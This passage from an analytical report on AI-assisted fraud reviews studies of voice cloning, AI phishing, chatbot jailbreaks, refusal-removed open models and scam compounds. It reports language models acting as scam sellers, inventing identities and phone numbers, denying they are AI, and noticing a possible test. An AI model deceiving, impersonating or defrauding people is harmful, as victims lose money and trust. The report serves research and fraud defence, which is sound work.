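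The listeners classified 37.5% of the clips correctly. Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than chance, which they put at 50%, but listeners could also say they were unsure, which the team counted as a mistake. A listener who was unsure a quarter of the time and guessed the rest would also score 37.5% on average. The team's separate analysis found that listeners had almost no ability to tell the voices apart, which fits guessing better than a consistent tendency to be wrong.

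For the bank-fraud script, 73% of listeners thought the synthetic voice was human in the calm version, and 59% did in the urgent version. Of those who heard the human recordings, 50% thought the calm one was AI and 68% thought the urgent one was. Listeners therefore judged the synthetic voice to be human more often than the real one, although 22 listeners and one script are too few to generalise from.

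Listeners often said they took pauses, breathing and words such as "um" as signs of a human speaker, and clear, smooth speech as a sign of a machine. The synthetic clips contained the same "uhs" and "ums" as the human ones because the team had written them into the scripts. This makes hesitation a poor test of whether a speaker is human, but the experiment can't show how much the hesitations helped the synthetic voices, since there were no versions without them.

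Longer conversations seem to make machines easier to recognise. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine voice systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. They then asked 397 people to judge from these recordings, and from others of two people talking, whether the second speaker was human. The judges mistook the voice systems for humans 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. In English conversations between people, they recognised the second speaker as human 87% of the time.

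The systems understood the conversations almost as well as people did, but their rhythm, intonation and emotional expression showed that they were machines. The team had collected the judgments by September 2025, and all nine systems are now at least a year old, so current ones may well do better.

The two studies also tested different things. Bhatti and colleagues used a prepared scam script, so the voice never had to react to anyone, and reading a scam can make a real person sound false. Heiding and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger sample. Participants identified AI callers as AI about 70% of the time, but recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. They seem to have been suspicious of everyone, which is sensible on a scam call but isn't evidence that they could hear a difference between AI and human voices.

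It is unclear whether familiarity with AI helps. In Li and colleagues' study, the judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Heiding and colleagues found no such advantage. The judges in the first study were playing an online game with points and a leaderboard, which may have made them listen more carefully.

Outside the laboratory, a radio presenter in Brisbane needed several minutes to realise that a property salesman on the phone was an AI, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). This is only one case, but the successful scam calls to the secretaries lasted about a minute and a half on average, less time than the presenter needed.

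People who realise that a caller is a machine may still do what it asks. After learning that the callers were AI, 82% of the volunteers who had played secretaries (197 of 240) said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 124 of the 240 revealed the secret, at least 81 people must have both revealed it and said they had noticed early. Some probably overestimated how quickly they had noticed, since they already knew the answer. Cooperating with a machine can be reasonable, though, because genuine companies use them too. One listener in the study by Bhatti and colleagues decided that a clip was AI and assumed that the bank was using it for customer service.

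Software may eventually do better than listeners. Li and colleagues found that nine general-purpose AI models were unreliable judges of whether a speaker was human, but they also trained a specialised model that performed well. It scores 18 features of the conversation, such as rhythm and emotional expression, then combines the scores into a verdict. Their recordings of the voice systems came from a professional studio, and a poor phone line or newer voices would be a harder test. Detecting a synthetic voice, whether by software or by ear, also doesn't show that a call is a scam, since legitimate callers can use synthetic voices and scammers can be human.

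### When criminals copy a particular voice

Voice cloning systems use a recording of someone to produce new sentences in a similar voice. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026), publicly available apps can do this with less than a minute of audio, which criminals can take from social media videos or voice messages.

Voice cloning adds little when a criminal poses as a bank's security team, because customers don't know what the real staff sound like and any pleasant voice is enough. Cloning matters more when the criminal poses as a relative or a well-known official.

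To test how convincing voice clones are, Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. The speakers were 100 public figures. Listeners answered "same" 59% of the time when the second recording was a clone of the first speaker, 69% when it was a real recording of that speaker from another occasion, and 26% when it was a real recording of someone else of the same gender and a similar age and accent.

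The clones therefore scored much closer to a genuine second recording than to a different person. Those two were 43 percentage points apart, and the clones scored 33 points above a different person, about three-quarters of the way to a genuine recording. People in this test often failed to recognise a real voice, which makes the 59% for clones more impressive than it would be if they always succeeded.

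Most listeners could not name the person they were hearing. Earlier research found that people are better at matching familiar voices, so the person's sister might notice a flaw that a stranger would miss. But she would be hearing the cloned voice over a phone, in a supposed emergency, and perhaps from a number she recognised.

Criminals can also use cloned voices in the other direction, by phoning the bank and posing as the customer. Some banks identify callers by voice. A program turns a recording into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and compares it with one made from the customer's earlier recording. If the vectors are a and b, a common measure of similarity is

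similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and lower the more their directions differ. The bank accepts the caller if the similarity is above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more customers, such as those with a cold.

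The best programs that Tang and Groh tested matched recordings to speakers with error rates below 2%. This is weak evidence that they protect against cloning, because under the labels used to measure those errors, a clone and its source are the same speaker. Tang and Groh warn that a bank's system trained on such labels would probably accept clones as the customer, including some that would sound like somebody else to a person.

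Tang and Groh instead suggest training software on listeners' judgments to flag those clones. Software that copied the majority's judgments perfectly would still accept the clone in at least 58% of the 400 pairs with a clone of the same speaker, because most listeners heard a different person in only 26% of those pairs and listeners were evenly split on another 16%. It would also reject some genuine customers, since listeners often failed to match two real recordings of the same person.

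## Experiments with written messages and model refusals

Written scams are even cheaper to automate than phone scams, so cost matters less here than whether people fall for the messages and whether models will write them.

### Phishing emails sent to older people

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in all, and a web server recorded who opened the links. Twelve people clicked, a rate of 11% per volunteer and about 4.5% per email.

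The lower figure is better for comparisons. Proofpoint found that 5.8% of the test emails its clients sent to their own employees fooled the recipient, according to Carrier Management (2025), which republished a Reuters investigation carried out with Heiding. The AI-written emails therefore did slightly worse than ordinary corporate tests, although employees and retired people may react differently. Because there were only 12 clicks, the true share of people who would click could plausibly be from 6% to 18%.

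Not everyone who clicks would also lose money. The volunteers who clicked saw a page explaining the study. A criminal's page would have asked for card or sign-in details, and some people would have stopped there. One of the 12, a retired doctor aged 85, had given his card details to a real phishing site the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. If, say, 4.5% of people click, a third of those enter their details, and the bank blocks half of the resulting payments, 0.75% of people would have money stolen.

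Heiding and Lermen had no human-written emails for comparison, so their results can't show whether the model's writing made people more likely to click. In an earlier study led by Heiding, ChatGPT's emails worked about as well on university students as emails written by people. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants rated model-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive. That comparison probably favours the model, because archived phishing emails are often ones that somebody has already recognised.

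Ratings and stated intentions can show which details make an email more believable, but not how many people would click when busy. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, for example, more personal emails seemed less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49). *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) measured intentions by showing people messages they knew to be simulated phishing and asking what they would do.

The volunteers Heiding and Lermen recruited may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. Members of a computer club may also know more about phishing than most people their age. But the Reuters reporters had narrowed several dozen emails down to the nine that seemed most likely to work, which probably raised the click rate, and a criminal could do the same.

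Heiding and Lermen also tested how willing six models were to write such emails, and found that it varied widely.

### A language model as the scammer

Many scams need a conversation after the first message. In November 2026, Squire tested whether ten current models would carry on such a conversation. Each model played a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or half of it if the buyer hesitates. The furniture never arrives. The instructions described this as an ordinary sale and never used the word "scam".

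The same model played the buyer, in one of four versions that differed in how much reassurance they needed. Each model had 30 conversations with each version. Of the 1,200 conversations in total, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. The table leaves out conversations in which the seller refused to take part or stopped selling and warned the buyer.

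| Buyer | What the buyer needed before paying | Paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Somewhere to send the money | 227 of 255 | 89% |
| Progressive | A delivery date and terms that didn't change | 227 of 260 | 87% |
| Cautious | Something to lower the risk, such as paying half on delivery | 233 of 253 | 92% |
| Guarded | A sign that the seller could be found again, such as a phone number | 50 of 236 | 21% |

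Nearly all the cautious buyers accepted an offer to pay half the money later, though they still lost $35. The guarded buyers rejected it because they would still be paying a stranger.

The models behaved very differently as sellers. xAI's Grok refused in all 120 conversations. Meta's Muse stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55, but took the money in 58 others. Anthropic's Claude Opus usually continued the sale but let the buyer pay on delivery, which protects the buyer because a scammer has nothing to deliver. Claude Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT took money from most of the easier buyers and agreed to payment on delivery with nearly all the guarded ones.

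Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often gave guarded buyers an invented name or phone number. These models received 46 of the 50 payments that guarded buyers made. One of them gave a phone number in 16 conversations with guarded buyers, and the buyer paid in all 16.

Counting refusals would be a poor way to measure how safe each model was for the buyer. Opus refused or gave a warning in only seven conversations and Sonnet in none, but Opus took the buyer's money in 25 and Sonnet in 78. Squire recommends judging models by what happens to the victim's money.

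Recognising the scam helped, but not reliably. The seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages in 472 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. In one conversation, for instance, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". This intention did not protect the buyer, because the model had no furniture to deliver and no van.

Opus may have been more careful because it suspected a test. That possibility appeared in its reasoning in 38 conversations, sometimes because the seller's payment address ended in "example.com". It might take the money more often in a real scam, where the address would look normal.

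Some warnings failed because the buyer was also a model. In 35 conversations, Muse's buyer reasoned that a warning was a prompt injection (text planted to make a model disobey its instructions), a mistake that a human buyer would be unlikely to make.

### What carries over to banks and brokers

Conversation would also be cheap in financial scams. Squire's conversations cost about 1.5 cents each for both sides, and a scammer would pay only for the seller's side. If a victim pays $35 and laundering takes 30%, the scammer keeps $24.50. Even at the full 1.5 cents, that covers the cost of conversation if about one person in 1,600 pays. A human scammer who earns $10 an hour and spends ten minutes on each conversation would need one in 15 to pay. Real people would probably take longer to persuade than the simulated buyers, who usually paid by the third turn, but if each conversation cost ten times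 as much, about one payer in 160 would still be enough.

A model posing as a bank's security team could also invent proof of identity, such as a name, a staff number and a "direct line", as easily as Squire's sellers invented phone numbers. All 33 of those numbers were in a range reserved for fiction, but the experiment didn't allow buyers to ring them and find out. In a real scam, a customer who rang the number could reach an accomplice.

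The 61% success rate doesn't generalize. Squire's buyers were models told to want the furniture, and they knew they were in a simulation. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each simulated victim to act as an ordinary user in a possibly suspicious situation. The scammer succeeded in only about 4% to 5% of their 18,648 conversations, which covered ten kinds of fraud in English and Chinese. The scams and models differed too, but the victims' instructions probably explain much of the gap. Neither figure is good evidence of how often real people would pay.

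The sums were also small. Someone might risk $35 on free furniture without much thought, but moving $20,000 to a "safe account" is a much bigger decision. Fear could make people comply anyway, but Squire's friendly seller never tried to frighten anyone, so the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't test whether the same models would pose as a bank. More of them might refuse, because an instruction to impersonate a named bank is more obviously deceptive than an instruction to charge for delivery.

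### Advice to a criminal and work done for one

A large evaluation by a team from the UK government's AI Security Institute seems to conflict with these findings. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) found that text models gave little useful help with fraud. The team asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each test was a series of 12 requests that followed the crime from planning to finding more victims.

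Another model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured how directly a criminal could use the answer, where 2 meant generic information and 4 meant ready-to-use material. The second measured how much information the answer gave, where 2 meant what a basic web search would find. On the first scale, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and on the second, 67.5% did. Only 5.6% of answers contained ready-to-use material.

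The comparison with a web search is limited because the graders relied on experts' views of what a search would find, and nobody measured what people actually found. The team also made little effort to get past refusals and said that more determined users would probably get more help. Requests that sounded harmless got somewhat better answers than openly criminal ones, but the scores were still low.

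The results from Squire and from Mai and colleagues are compatible because Mai and colleagues tested how well a model advises a criminal, while Squire tested whether it would do the criminal's work. A gang that has made fake bank calls for years already knows the "safe account" story, and a beginner can read it in the banks' own warnings. The gang needs someone to tell the story thousands of times. In the cost model, good advice lowers the fixed cost of starting a scam, while cheap labour lowers c, the cost of each contact.

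Results for two versions of Claude Sonnet show how much giving advice on a scam can differ from carrying one out. Version 4.5 gave the least usable advice of any model in the British evaluation, averaging a score of 1.45 even when the requests sounded harmless. Version 5.5 took the buyer's money in 65% of Squire's conversations. The difference may come partly from changes between the versions and partly from Squire's instructions, which looked like an ordinary sale.

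Getting usable answers 5.6% of the time could also be enough for a criminal, who may need only one good email and can send it to a million people.

### What a refusal costs

Reuters found that chatbots could refuse a request and then carry out the same request a few minutes later in a new conversation. A refusal then costs the criminal only another attempt. If an attempt costs a and the model complies with a share s of them, the average cost of one success is

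a / s

If each attempt costs one cent and a model complies one time in ten, a criminal would pay ten cents on average for a phishing email. The same email can go to a million people, which makes the cost of writing it negligible per recipient. A model that never complies can't be used this way, however many attempts the criminal makes.

Refusals could be a bigger obstacle to automated conversations, because the model has to comply at every turn. A model with a 10% chance of refusing at each turn would get through a conversation of 20 replies only 12% of the time. Each failure may also lose a victim who was about to pay. In the simulations by Yuan and colleagues, roughly a quarter of the conversations broke down, mostly because of the models' safety rules, and usually within three turns. A scammer could have another model or a person take over, but that adds work.

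The cost also depends on the other models available, since a criminal can choose whichever capable model refuses least. In Squire's experiment, eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, and four of those cost less than half a cent per payment. Grok's 120 refusals would have saved few victims, because a scammer could have switched to another model. A model's refusals would matter much more if it were the only capable one available.

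A criminal also can't assume that a model will keep complying. An earlier version of Grok had written some of the emails that Heiding and Lermen sent to the older volunteers. But models can also become more compliant. A former OpenAI safety researcher told Reuters that companies have a commercial reason to avoid strict rules, because users who meet too many refusals may go to a competitor.

There is some evidence that refusals hinder real criminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied discussions on cybercrime forums and concluded that models' safeguards were helping to stop new kinds of harm from growing. Most of the AI use they found involved mainstream products, where those safeguards apply. However, they studied the online underground, not large criminal organisations, which can more easily afford to run their own models.

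### Models that criminals can run themselves

The company that makes an open-weight model can't monitor downloaded copies or cut off access to them. People can also alter a copy so that it stops refusing requests. This used to take time and expertise, but a newer method has made it much easier, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024. Many people may want such models for legitimate reasons, so the number doesn't measure criminal use.

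Many open models will write phishing material without being altered. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) tested eight open models offline. When asked to classify requests, the models correctly identified up to 96% of the phishing ones, but many still produced the material when asked for it. Compliance reached 98.5% for phone scams. Both percentages are the highest in the study, not averages. The team labelled most of the requests by the majority verdict of five open models, so the 96% partly reflects how well such models agree with one another.

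Still, the gap suggests that these models often comply with requests they can recognise as phishing. Mishra and colleagues trained separate filters that identified phishing requests with up to 98.27% accuracy. A company could put such a filter in front of its chatbot, but a criminal running a private copy of the model would leave the filter out.

Refusals seem to withhold ready-to-use material more than knowledge. In the British evaluation, the two models altered to remove their refusals gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers, about four times the overall rate. Their share of high scores on the information scale was only slightly above the overall figure (10.7% against 7.5%).

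The AI Security Institute's summary of the results, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the useful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. But if every model and setting received the same number of requests, the two altered models produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers. The rest must have come from models that nobody had altered this way, even if some had weak safeguards to begin with.

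A criminal who runs a model privately has to rent or buy suitable computers and keep them working, and may have to settle for a less capable model. The lower capability could matter in a long conversation with a wary customer, but hardly in a two-sentence text about a suspicious payment.

### Requests that look harmless

It is hard to decide when a model should refuse to write a text about a suspicious payment, because banks send the same kind of text. Heiding and Lermen point out that the words can be identical, and the fraud may lie entirely in who sends the message and where its link or phone number leads. In Reuters' tests, four of the six chatbots eventually wrote fake messages from the US tax authority or a major bank. Refusing would have been right, but it would have hindered a criminal very little, since anyone who has received a real bank alert can copy it.

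Stricter refusals would also affect legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot to draft a fraud alert for bank customers, and 100 of them are criminals. If the chatbot refuses 90% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else, it turns away 90 criminals and 495 legitimate users. The other ten criminals get a text they can reuse or sell.

Companies test how often their models give harmful answers to harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 rarely did either when tested on single requests. But good results on requests that are clearly harmful or harmless don't show how a model handles ambiguous ones.

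The word "scam" in a prompt may strongly affect whether a model refuses. Yuan and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT models out of their study because the models refused to write scam content at the first turn. In Squire's experiment, the instructions described a sale, and a later GPT model played the seller in all 120 of its conversations. The two studies used different GPT versions, so the wording may not fully explain the difference in refusals.

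Separate filters also miss scam messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested three filters on model-written conversations, 250 of each kind. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which used urgent threats, and 75.6% of the overpayment scams, in which someone claims to have overpaid and asks for money back. It flagged only 2% of the conversations from the early, friendly stages of a romance scam, and in each case a harmless message triggered the flag. The other two filters, designed mainly to detect abusive language, caught none of the tax or overpayment scams.

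A fake tax official is easier to catch than a "broker" who spends weeks getting to know an investor, because each of the broker's messages may be harmless and the scam becomes visible only when the chat turns to money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* suggests analysing whole conversations for this shift instead of checking one message at a time. A company that hosts a model could do this, but a scammer could avoid detection by having a person send the request for payment, so that the model writes only the friendly messages.

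## What is known of criminals' use of language models

In the guarded scam compounds of Southeast Asia, criminal syndicates make people defraud strangers online. Junior workers win a victim's trust by text and then pass the victim to a senior colleague, who takes the money. Traffickers have brought people to scam centres from nearly 80 countries, according to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026). Workers who get out can describe what they did, which gives researchers an unusually close view of how criminals use language models.

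### Inside the compounds

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews with 145 romance-baiting insiders, conducted between 2022 and 2025. In romance baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake crypto investment. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

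The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, using floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing figures confirmed by personnel staff. They found that 87% of the staff looked for victims and built trust with them, mostly through repetitive text conversations. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran the technology or managed everyone else. The paper applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but other compounds may divide the work differently.

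Much of the writing followed scripts. One survivor described copying and pasting prepared dialogue. Another had to learn each victim's age, job and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. This filtering serves the same purpose as the far-fetched emails Herley studied. If a model wrote the weeks of messages that follow, the compounds could be less selective.

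The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. The insiders had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance.

| Task | How common among the 34 | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Translating messages, improving their tone and drafting replies | At least 75% | The model wrote, and a worker copied and sent |
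| Short video calls to "prove" an identity | At least 75% | A person on camera, with software swapping the face |
| Varying the first message, such as a "wrong number" text | Under 35% | The model, in pilots |
| Answering several victims at once | Under 35% | One worker with model-written replies, in pilots |
| Building trust for weeks without a worker | No reports | |
| Getting the victim to invest | No reports of automation | Senior staff |

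The models therefore mostly assisted people. The researchers had reports of automation only at first contact, although they also saw it spreading into early trust-building. The compounds may well have automated more since then, because models have improved.

The researchers found the 34 insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and several may have come from the same few compounds. The same result from a random sample would suggest that at least 90% of such workers used ChatGPT, but this sample doesn't support that estimate.

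Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model's replies. In a hypothetical case, a worker who costs the compound $20 a day and sends 40 replies in each of 20 chats costs 2.5 cents per reply, so a model would have to cost less than that to save money. If the worker costs only $5 a day, the threshold falls to about 0.6 cents. Squire's short furniture conversations cost 1.5 cents each for both sides, so models may already be cheap enough, although a chat that lasts for weeks costs more per reply because the model has to process a longer history.

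A compound can also save money without replacing anyone. If a language model drafts replies and this lets the same worker run 40 chats instead of 20, the labour cost per chat halves.

Jacqueline Burns Koven of Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, told a US Senate committee that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have fallen noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). Like the holiday drop in CoGUI emails, this suggests that people still do much of the work, though it may only mean that the money launderers take a holiday.

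### A week of conversation with a model

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested whether a language model could build trust by itself. Volunteers, recruited mainly from a university, were told the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, and the other, without the volunteers' knowledge, was a language model pretending to be one.

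On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% (about ten) complied with the model and 18% (about four) with the human. The volunteers also rated the model as more trustworthy.

The researchers call the difference in compliance significant, but with so few people, that depends on how many installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If only three did, the figure would be 7%, above the 5% that researchers usually allow.

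The comparison was also uneven. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not scammers with months of practice. They recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app, and some people would install one but not the other.

The model may have done better largely because it was more attentive. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". When it forgot someone's name, a simple excuse was enough. Asking it directly whether it was an AI would not have exposed it either. In a separate test, the researchers asked this of three companies' models that had been told to pose as a person, and the models denied being AI in all 300 sessions.

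After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. The volunteers may also have found it easier because they could compare two partners and knew that exactly one was a machine, advantages that a scammer's target doesn't have.

The model's advantage probably would not carry over much to a ten-minute call from someone posing as a bank. The caller does not have a week to recall details and express interest, as the model did, and has to rely on authority and fear. The model could take minutes to answer a text, but a long pause on the phone would sound odd. Installing a free app is also much less risky than moving savings. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, while a bank customer can hang up. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, which is closer to such a call, the best AI voices did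 about as well as human ones.

The result is more relevant to a fake broker who courts an investor for weeks, although the broker eventually has to ask for money. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) stretches the result much further, using the 46% and 18% figures to support an argument about AI fraud in general. Its main example is a fake video call that cost a company about $25 million. Both papers call the human partners "human operators", so readers could easily mistake them for real scammers.

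### What OpenAI saw on its own service

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bans accounts that it links to scams and publishes some of the cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several, and the closest to the scams in earlier sections is a recovery scam, very likely run from Cambodia. The scammers invented at least six law firms, posed as real lawyers and used a fake version of the FBI complaint centre's website, where clicking "file a complaint" led to a Telegram account. They claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised them and that they charged nothing until victims had all their money back, but then asked for fees and deposits in advance.

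The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style. Some also used it to produce lawyers' registration records and a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. These documents serve the same purpose as the fake staff badges that FINRA describes. They also used ChatGPT to write confidentiality agreements, which discouraged victims from asking anyone else for help.

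OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second network in Cambodia, whose members posed as law enforcement and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. The network also ran romance, gambling and investment scams. Its members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to create images of legal notices, passports, share-purchase confirmations and a crypto trading screen.

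A third group sent texts inviting Americans to WhatsApp groups with names similar to a legitimate investment firm's, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). Anyone who joined saw about six people discussing investments: an "expert" and several investors with varying confidence. The scammers had produced the whole discussion and translated it from Chinese in one block. With the model, they did not need to find six people who could write convincing English.

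None of these cases involves someone posing as a bank's security team or a financial regulator. That is only weak evidence that criminals don't use ChatGPT for such impersonation, because a request to translate a two-sentence bank alert looks innocent and OpenAI may never notice it.

The most automated case was a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. People who clicked on its advertisements reached a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, automated replies and workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation, and a "mentor" then pressed the victim to pay for a series of tasks. The compound insiders described a similar arrangement, with automation at the start and people handling the stages closer to payment. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising did much to attract victims, and found no sign that AI-written content was decisive by itself.

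OpenAI's main evidence about these scams is what the scammers typed or pasted into ChatGPT. It can't see whether they sent a draft, how the victim answered on Telegram or whether any money moved. Judging by their own messages, the dating scammers seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. It also couldn't confirm what the victims of the other two Cambodian networks had lost.

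OpenAI also can't see what criminals do with other models, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the users it bans increasingly seem to combine several. The company can describe only the users it catches, so careful criminals are probably under-represented. Some of those it caught were easy to identify, including isolated cases in which users in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

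OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it for scams. The estimate can include only the criminal use that OpenAI recognises. It also doesn't account for how many people each use affects, since a single scam text can go to a million phones and each check helps one person.

### The FBI's first count of complaints that mention AI

The FBI first counted "AI related" complaints in its 2025 figures. There were 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, and they accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of all losses. The label means only that the information in the complaint refers to AI.

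This count, like the figure for government impersonation, depends on what victims noticed, so it probably misses most scams in which criminals used a language model. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion in 2025 to crypto investment scams, which the FBI attributes largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If the 34 insiders were typical, criminals used AI somewhere in most of those scams. Even half of the $7.2 billion would be four times the FBI's total for losses involving AI.

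The FBI reports that investment complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. These figures don't prove that, because most of the criminals could also have used no AI. The interviews are better evidence for the FBI's conclusion.

People aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Older people may notice AI less often, or criminals may use different methods on them.

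The count can also be too high. A complaint about a fake fund that promised to trade with AI would fit the definition even if a person wrote the entire sales pitch. The label also covers cloned voices and fake images, so the total isn't a count of scams that used language models.

Even a perfect count of AI use would not measure the losses that AI caused:

losses caused by AI = losses with AI − losses the same criminals would have caused without it

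Suppose a gang takes $100,000 a month, starts translating its messages with ChatGPT, and then takes $110,000 a month. If the translation explains the whole increase, AI caused $10,000 of the monthly losses. The FBI would count all $110,000 as AI-related if every victim mentioned AI, and none of it if no victim did.

The averages are also misleading. Complaints that mention AI averaged about $39,900 in losses, nearly twice the $20,700 for all complaints, partly because investment fraud, where losses are high, made up 19% of the AI complaints and only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, complaints that mention AI averaged $145,100, 22% more than the overall average of $118,500. Some of that difference may exist because people who lose more describe the scam in greater detail. The FBI's breakdown by type also covers only about 13,500 of the AI complaints, so investment fraud's share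 of them could be higher.

### Do AI tools make scams 4.5 times as lucrative?

Burns Koven gave the Senate committee a Chainalysis comparison between crypto scams that had visibly paid certain AI vendors and those that hadn't.

| | Paid an AI vendor | No visible payment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount taken per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
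| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Chainalysis identified the first group through crypto payments to Chinese vendors, many of them on Telegram, who sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. It didn't observe whether or how the scammers used these tools.

Burns Koven acknowledges that the second group includes scammers who buy AI tools by ordinary means, such as a bank card. It probably also includes many gangs whose workers use ChatGPT every day. The comparison is therefore between customers of particular vendors and all other scammers, not between scams with and without AI.

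Burns Koven suggests that AI lets scammers manage more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the first group and $133 for the second. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it fits the first suggestion better, since it suggests that the AI vendors' customers received many more payments rather than larger ones.

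They may have been bigger gangs to begin with. The same testimony describes scams that use purchased phishing kits as 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that use social media accounts bought in bulk as 238 times as effective. Buying accounts in bulk is very unlikely to multiply a gang's income by 238. It is much more likely that large operations buy them in bulk and small ones don't.

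An invented example shows that the same explanation could account for the whole 4.5-fold difference. Suppose 16 large scams take $5 million each and 84 small ones take $500,000 each. The operators of 12 large scams but only 8 small ones buy AI tools, and the tools have no effect on anyone's income. The 20 scams with AI tools then take $3.2 million on average and the other 80 take $725,000, so those with the tools take 4.4 times as much.

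The tools may still have helped. Chainalysis could test this by comparing each scam's income before and after its first payment to an AI vendor with the income of similar scams that never paid one. This should be possible because blockchains record the date of every payment. The test would not be conclusive, since a gang might buy the tools because it was already expanding. Syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools themselves, according to UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, so some gangs may also have better access to them.

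In March 2026 INTERPOL repeated the figure in its threat assessment, citing Chainalysis in a footnote. The assessment described AI-enabled fraud as an estimated 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud, but Chainalysis had measured revenue. A gang that takes 4.5 times as much may not make 4.5 times the profit if it also pays more for workers, tools and laundering. INTERPOL also applied a result about crypto scams to financial fraud generally. Its press release (INTERPOL, 2026) left out the word "estimated" and the source. Readers could easily mistake the figure's three appearances for separate findings, but they all come from Chainalysis's result.

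INTERPOL also says that "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, can plan and execute entire fraud schemes. The steps it lists include breaking into computer systems, choosing valuable data and setting a ransom, and the example it cites is a threat report by Anthropic from August 2025. These steps describe extortion after a computer break-in and don't include persuading a bank customer to make a payment, which the compounds still left to their most skilled staff. INTERPOL's account therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with that of the compound insiders, who reported no fully automated scams.

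## Checking that a call really comes from the bank

When a scammer phones in a bank's name, the bank has no record of making the call, whether the caller is a person or a language model. Several banks now let customers or their phones check during a call whether the bank has a record of making it. Phone companies can also check the number a call displays, and customers can hang up and ring the bank themselves.

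In 2025, the average loss in British authorised payment scams that involved calls or texts was nearly twice as high as in those that didn't. Scams involving calls or texts made up 17% of cases but 28% of losses, according to UK Finance figures quoted in *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a statement by the British communications regulator Ofcom.

### Three ways to check the bank's record

In 2023 the British online bank Monzo added a feature called "call status" to its app. It works as follows.

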